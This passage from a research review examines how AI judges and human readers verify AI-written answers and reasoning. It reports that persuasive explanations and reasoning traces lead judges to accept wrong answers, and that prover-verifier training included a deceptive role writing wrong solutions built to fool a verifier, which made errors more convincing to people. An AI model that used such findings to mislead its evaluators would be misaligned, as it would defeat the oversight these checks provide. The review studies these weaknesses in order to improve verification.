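| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.6% | 59.4% → 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (the writer) | 52.2% | 82.3% → 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 64.6% → 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9% | 59.4% → 69.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 38.5% → 36.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.2% | 71.9% → 65.6% |

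Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges that did not accept more wrong answers when shown explanations. Explanations barely changed Gemini's decisions, but they helped Luna distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On a separate set of images, however, explanations did make Luna more likely to accept answers.

### Finding broken and missing steps

A judge may also have to decide whether the reasoning itself is sound. Mittal and Arike (March 2026) tested this in *C2-Faith* with 450 maths solutions in which people had verified every step. They replaced one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible one that didn't follow, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". Judges first saw the solution only up to the altered step and said whether that step followed. In a separate test, they had to find the faulty step in the whole solution.

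| Judge | Caught the faulty step | False alarms on sound steps | Reported an error in a faulty solution | Picked the right step | False alarms on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges were good at checking a step that someone had pointed out, but much worse at checking a whole solution. They reported errors in 40–55% of flawless solutions, perhaps partly because being asked to find a faulty step implies that there is one. O4-mini, a reasoning model, did best overall. The faulty steps it accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught, which suggests that errors in ordinary words are harder to detect.

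Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps removed, the average ratings were still 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1, which served as the reference and could see which steps were missing, gave an average of only 2.2. Its ratings are also a model's opinion and may be too strict or too lenient, but the judges' ratings correlated only weakly with them across solutions.

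People missed most omissions in the moral scenarios in *Critical or Compliant?*, and models also had trouble with them. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 30–68% of omissions, compared with 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details. In a follow-up with five attempts at each reasoning chain, the judge caught every contradiction in all five attempts but missed 58% of the omissions in all five.

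How well an AI judge detects omissions depends heavily on the wording of the request. Definitions of the error types helped one judge find 79% of omissions. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises raised this to 90%, but also raised false alarms on clean chains from 20% to 50%. Its overall ability to tell chains with omissions from clean ones, measured by d', fell from 1.65 to 1.28. Published accounts of the six-model comparison disagree about which wording it used, so those models might do better with clearer instructions.

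### Do judges prefer longer answers?

Early AI judges often preferred longer answers, and the 2026 evidence on newer judges conflicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs of chatbot answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a length bias in all five of the 2026 judges it tested, even though the tendency of earlier judges to favour an answer because of its position had almost disappeared.

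The choice of answers may explain part of the conflict. Norman and colleagues used one set of instructions and pairs of naturally written answers, which differed in many ways besides length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three of the five judges, including a Llama model, preferred the longer version, a Claude model tended to prefer the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five correctly preferred the longer one.

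Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) report in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that wordiness and expressions of confidence changed judges' decisions even when the underlying summaries were identical.

### Does it help if the judge reasons first?

A judge that works out its own answer should depend less on someone else's argument. Cai and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly with extended thinking. As a judge in the main test, GPT-5.4 got 59% of them right, so it was probably using much less of its ability than it could have.

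But the effect remained when the judges reasoned before giving a verdict. Cai and colleagues tested this and several numerical rating scales. In these tests, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the main test.

Knowing the answer didn't fully protect the judges either. They answered 70 easy questions correctly 93% of the time when asked directly, but persuasive explanations still raised their acceptance of wrong answers to those questions from 16% to 23%.

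Other evidence suggests that extra reasoning has limited benefits. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult comparisons, and that deeper reasoning improved consistency only slightly. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models in four families and found that none of the reasoning models was less prone to cognitive biases. That study did not test judges, so its evidence is indirect.

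### Better judges or better writers?

The problem may fade as judges improve. Tu and colleagues found that traces misled the weak judges most, and Cai and colleagues found that explanations affected open models more than proprietary ones. Judges have also become much better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct labels, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the labels 67% of the time, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test whether adding a trace would change these decisions.

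Alternatively, the gap in ability between judge and writer may matter more than the judge's ability alone. Better judges would then gain little if the models they judge improve just as quickly. Tu and colleagues' results for four writers allow a rough test. The table shows the share of wrong answers on Natural Questions that each judge accepted, without and with the writer's trace.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B as writer (23% right) | Qwen3-14B (31% right) | Qwen3-32B (36% right) | DeepSeek-V3.1 (46% right) |
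|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 51% → 88% | 57% → 91% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 29% → 37% | 32% → 38% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 49% → 50% | 48% → 39% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 4% → 1% | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |

These rates are calculated from the published results. One published figure for Claude with Qwen3-14B doesn't fit the others, so the table uses the value that its overall acceptance rate implies.

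DeepSeek's reasoning traces swayed every judge. Without the traces, every judge in the table except Claude accepted a smaller share of DeepSeek's wrong answers than of any Qwen model's, so harder-to-spot errors don't explain the effect. The traces also made Claude worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more willing to accept answers. It accepted more wrong answers but fewer right ones, and its d', which measures this ability, fell from about 2.6 to 0.4.

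A simple gap in ability doesn't explain all the results, though. DeepSeek-V3.1 was as easily swayed by its own traces as the weaker judges were, although writer and judge were the same model and so had no gap. Larger Qwen writers were more accurate, but their traces were not steadily more misleading to the strong judges. In the image experiment, GPT-5.4 mini's explanations swayed GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, both of which were better at answering the questions.

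Some feature of DeepSeek's traces may influence judges more than the model's accuracy does. Tu and colleagues suggest that the traces look especially plausible and well structured, but did not test this. The traces may also express less doubt or contain fewer visible mistakes than Qwen's. Researchers could test these explanations by attaching reasoning from different models to the same wrong answers and letting the judges reason for as long as they need. Until then, a developer who has tested a judge on one model's reasoning can't assume it will judge another model's equally well.

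## What keeps confidence in line with accuracy?

Of the remedies researchers have tested, rewarding a model for honest confidence has the clearest effect on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Steps that slow readers down often help them reject wrong answers but can also make them reject right ones. For some mathematics, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to judge the prose of the proof.

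A remedy can reduce overconfidence without improving discrimination, and users would then still not know which answers to check.

### Rewarding honest confidence

When training rewards only correct answers, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a model loses nothing by claiming to be certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence, q, after each answer, and used this reward:

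R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a penalty for the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so a model gets the best average score by stating the true chance that its answer is right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, stating 100% scores 0.20 and stating 30% scores 0.27. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true chance gives the best expected score. A model that does so scores p² on average, which grows with p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises its score.

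The Brier penalty alone would not encourage right answers, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Some other proper scoring rules would allow this even with the reward for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence earns about −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

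Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages across six other sets of questions.

| Method | Right answers, HotpotQA | ECE | AUC | Right answers, other sets | ECE | AUC |
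|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, confidence from a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correctness and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The first row is what we would expect from a model that assigns nearly 100% confidence to everything. The probe, a simple formula that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA but hardly improved discrimination. The new reward improved both calibration and discrimination, with little or no loss of accuracy.

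The model trained with the new reward also wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. The analysis helped, but the reward mattered more. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without one.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. After training on maths, the new reward gave an AUC of 0.67 on maths problems, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary reward. On other subjects, the new reward gave 0.60 and the ordinary reward 0.52. The model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

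Later work has found similar limits. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tested a reward based only on the Brier score, using another version of Qwen2.5-7B. On factual questions like those in training, the model had an AUC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.16. On school maths problems, which were not in its training, the AUC fell to 0.67 and the ECE rose to 0.33. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning as well as its confidence in the answer.

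### Making readers commit or pause

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think before accepting a recommendation. For example, an interface may require them to make their own decision, or to wait, before it shows the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs. Their 199 participants tried to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI system.

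When the AI was wrong, people who saw its recommendation with an ordinary explanation identified the right ingredient to replace only 8% of the time. Forcing raised this to 27%, but people without any AI help were right 49% of the time. Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference: people were right 57% of the time with it and 56% with ordinary explanations.

The gain on wrong recommendations must therefore have come with a loss on right ones. If a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, a loss of about 5 points on the right ones would cancel most of the 19-point gain, because right recommendations were more common. In that case, forcing would have made people somewhat better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones without improving the overall result.

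Forcing also helped people more if they enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, compared with 2% without it. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be due to chance.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made people more inclined to defer to AI.

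The type of question people are asked about an AI system's plan may affect how much they overrely on its output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Asking about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. People found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but this reduced overreliance less. Asking both kinds of question did not combine their benefits. Less overreliance doesn't by itself show better judgment, since people may also have become less willing to accept good drafts.

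Another approach is to make checking easier. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. It supports this with five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the maze.

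### Adjusting help to the user's trust

Users who distrust an AI system may need reasons to consider its advice, while those who trust it too much may need reasons to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients. Each participant answered 30 questions, first alone and then with AI advice. After learning the right answer to each question, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

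Doctors' trust in the AI affected how they handled both its wrong and its correct diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the system give an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. To measure the effect, they added the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that they accepted, counting only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI. In terms of the acceptance rates H and F, this total is:

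(1 − H) + F = 1 − (H − F)

The total falls only if people accept right advice more often relative to wrong advice, so a general drop in trust would not be enough. Supporting explanations reduced the total by 9–38% when trust was low, and reasons for doubt reduced it by 19–36% when trust was high. Both therefore seem to have helped people tell right advice from wrong advice.

Most of these experiments used a simulated AI system, but one used Llama-3.1-8B, now an old model, with 30 people per group. When people's trust was low or high, the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points. The share of correct final decisions rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

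Always showing supporting explanations made them less useful and made doctors less accurate. Forcing people to wait ten seconds before deciding reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds without giving new reasons did not overcome distrust.

The method is hard to use outside an experiment because ordinary users don't rate their trust after every answer and often don't learn whether the answer was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from the course of the interaction, but none reliably identified moments of low or high trust.

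### Making long traces easier to check

Long reasoning traces take a lot of effort to read. Bhambri and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's traces were more mentally demanding, took more effort and caused more frustration than summaries, post-hoc explanations or traces built by an algorithm. In interviews for *ReTrace*, readers described scrolling endlessly through the raw text and compared it to a book without chapters. One said that insights could be missed "because I just give up on reading it".

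The visual displays in *ReTrace* helped readers follow the traces but did not make them better at judging the answers. Of the 18 participants, 17 judged the answer correctly with the raw trace, 17 with one display and 16 with the other. The problems were too easy to reveal much of a difference.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check solutions to school maths problems. The solutions appeared as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. Each student saw nine solutions with errors and one without.

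| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Located the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The results in the first column could reflect greater suspicion among students, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group. The second column is better evidence, since suspicion alone doesn't help a student locate an error. The interactive formats also added a summary of the problem and colour-coded its numbers, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the layout of the steps. The published statistics appear to contain a copying error, because they give the same test result for accuracy, error location and time, but separate comparisons also favour the interactive formats.

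Software can also flag suspicious steps. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users, many of whom found long reasoning traces repetitive and poorly organised. The researchers then built ReasonDiag, which searches the web to check facts and translates reasoning steps into formal logic to test whether they follow. In 13 traces that people had annotated sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its warnings were correct. Simply asking GPT-5 to classify each sentence found fewer of the errors (66%), but more of its warnings were correct (43%).

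ReasonDiag can still point users to steps worth checking. One participant used it to examine a DeepSeek R1 trace about a baseball player's statistics. The model had recalled a figure and marked it as uncertain, then later repeated it as fact without finding new evidence. Sixteen users rated the tool's help in judging correctness at 6 out of 7 on average, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether their judgments improved.

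### Debate and training for legibility

In a debate, two AI models defend opposing answers, and a judge who knows less about the question chooses between them. Proponents hope that exposing a false claim will be easier than defending one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate using questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. With debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any arguments. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges had to choose one of two answers, so greater suspicion alone could not have produced this gain.

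However, a program checked the debaters' quotations against the story, which gave the judges an important advantage. Palod and colleagues (2026) showed readers arguments for and against an answer to hard science problems without such a check, and the benefit was small and uncertain. Debate may therefore work best when the judge can rely on at least some of the evidence. It also offers little protection if both debaters share a false belief.

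Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A stronger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and, in a separate role, wrong solutions that would fool it.

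As training continued, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit became better at judging solutions from the helpful role but worse at judging those from the deceptive one. Training for legibility therefore helps people only if the solutions are meant to be correct, and it can also make errors more convincing. The legible model also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct.

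This conflict seems to persist with reasoning models, since the R1 traces that helped most in training were also the hardest for people to follow. Developers may therefore have to choose between reasoning that helps a model most and reasoning that people can easily check, or else have the model write a separate explanation for readers.

### Checks that don't depend on prose

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so an elegant proof gets the same check as a long or nearly unreadable one. Lean lets users assume a claim without proving it, but it can list every assumption a result depends on.

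This kind of check is especially good at finding missing steps, which both people and AI judges tend to overlook. In the earlier example, a model solved x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x and missed the solution x = 0. Lean would reject that step because its rule for cancelling x requires a proof that x is not zero, and no such proof exists here.

Lean would also have exposed the gap in the AI-written proof about a random process from *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). "Every starting point" and "almost every starting point" are different statements in Lean, so it would not have accepted the cited theorem as completing the proof.

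People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. If someone translated the problem above as "there is a number x for which x² = 3x", x = 3 would prove it, and Lean would accept the proof. But the original problem was to find every such number. Some of Lean's conventions may also surprise readers. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on).

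Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject and the formal definitions. An AI system may also describe the statement in clear English, and if that description is wrong, its fluency could mislead a reader who doesn't check the formal version. Even experts can misstate a theorem, as the audit of *Annals of Mathematics* papers showed. A faithful translation of a false statement can't be proved, which may expose the mistake, but someone must then decide which missing assumption the author intended.

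Most questions people ask AI systems have no such check. Lean can confirm that a result in physics follows from certain equations, but not that the equations describe the real system. It can't establish whether a patient has anaemia, what caused a war, whether a photograph shows a particular breed of dog, or whether an action is morally acceptable.

Translating everyday arguments into logic doesn't solve this problem. ReasonDiag's logic checker rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, and ordinary reasoning contains many harmless ones. Even if every step followed logically, someone would still have to check the premises by examining the patient, reading the historical records or consulting another source that doesn't depend on the model's account.
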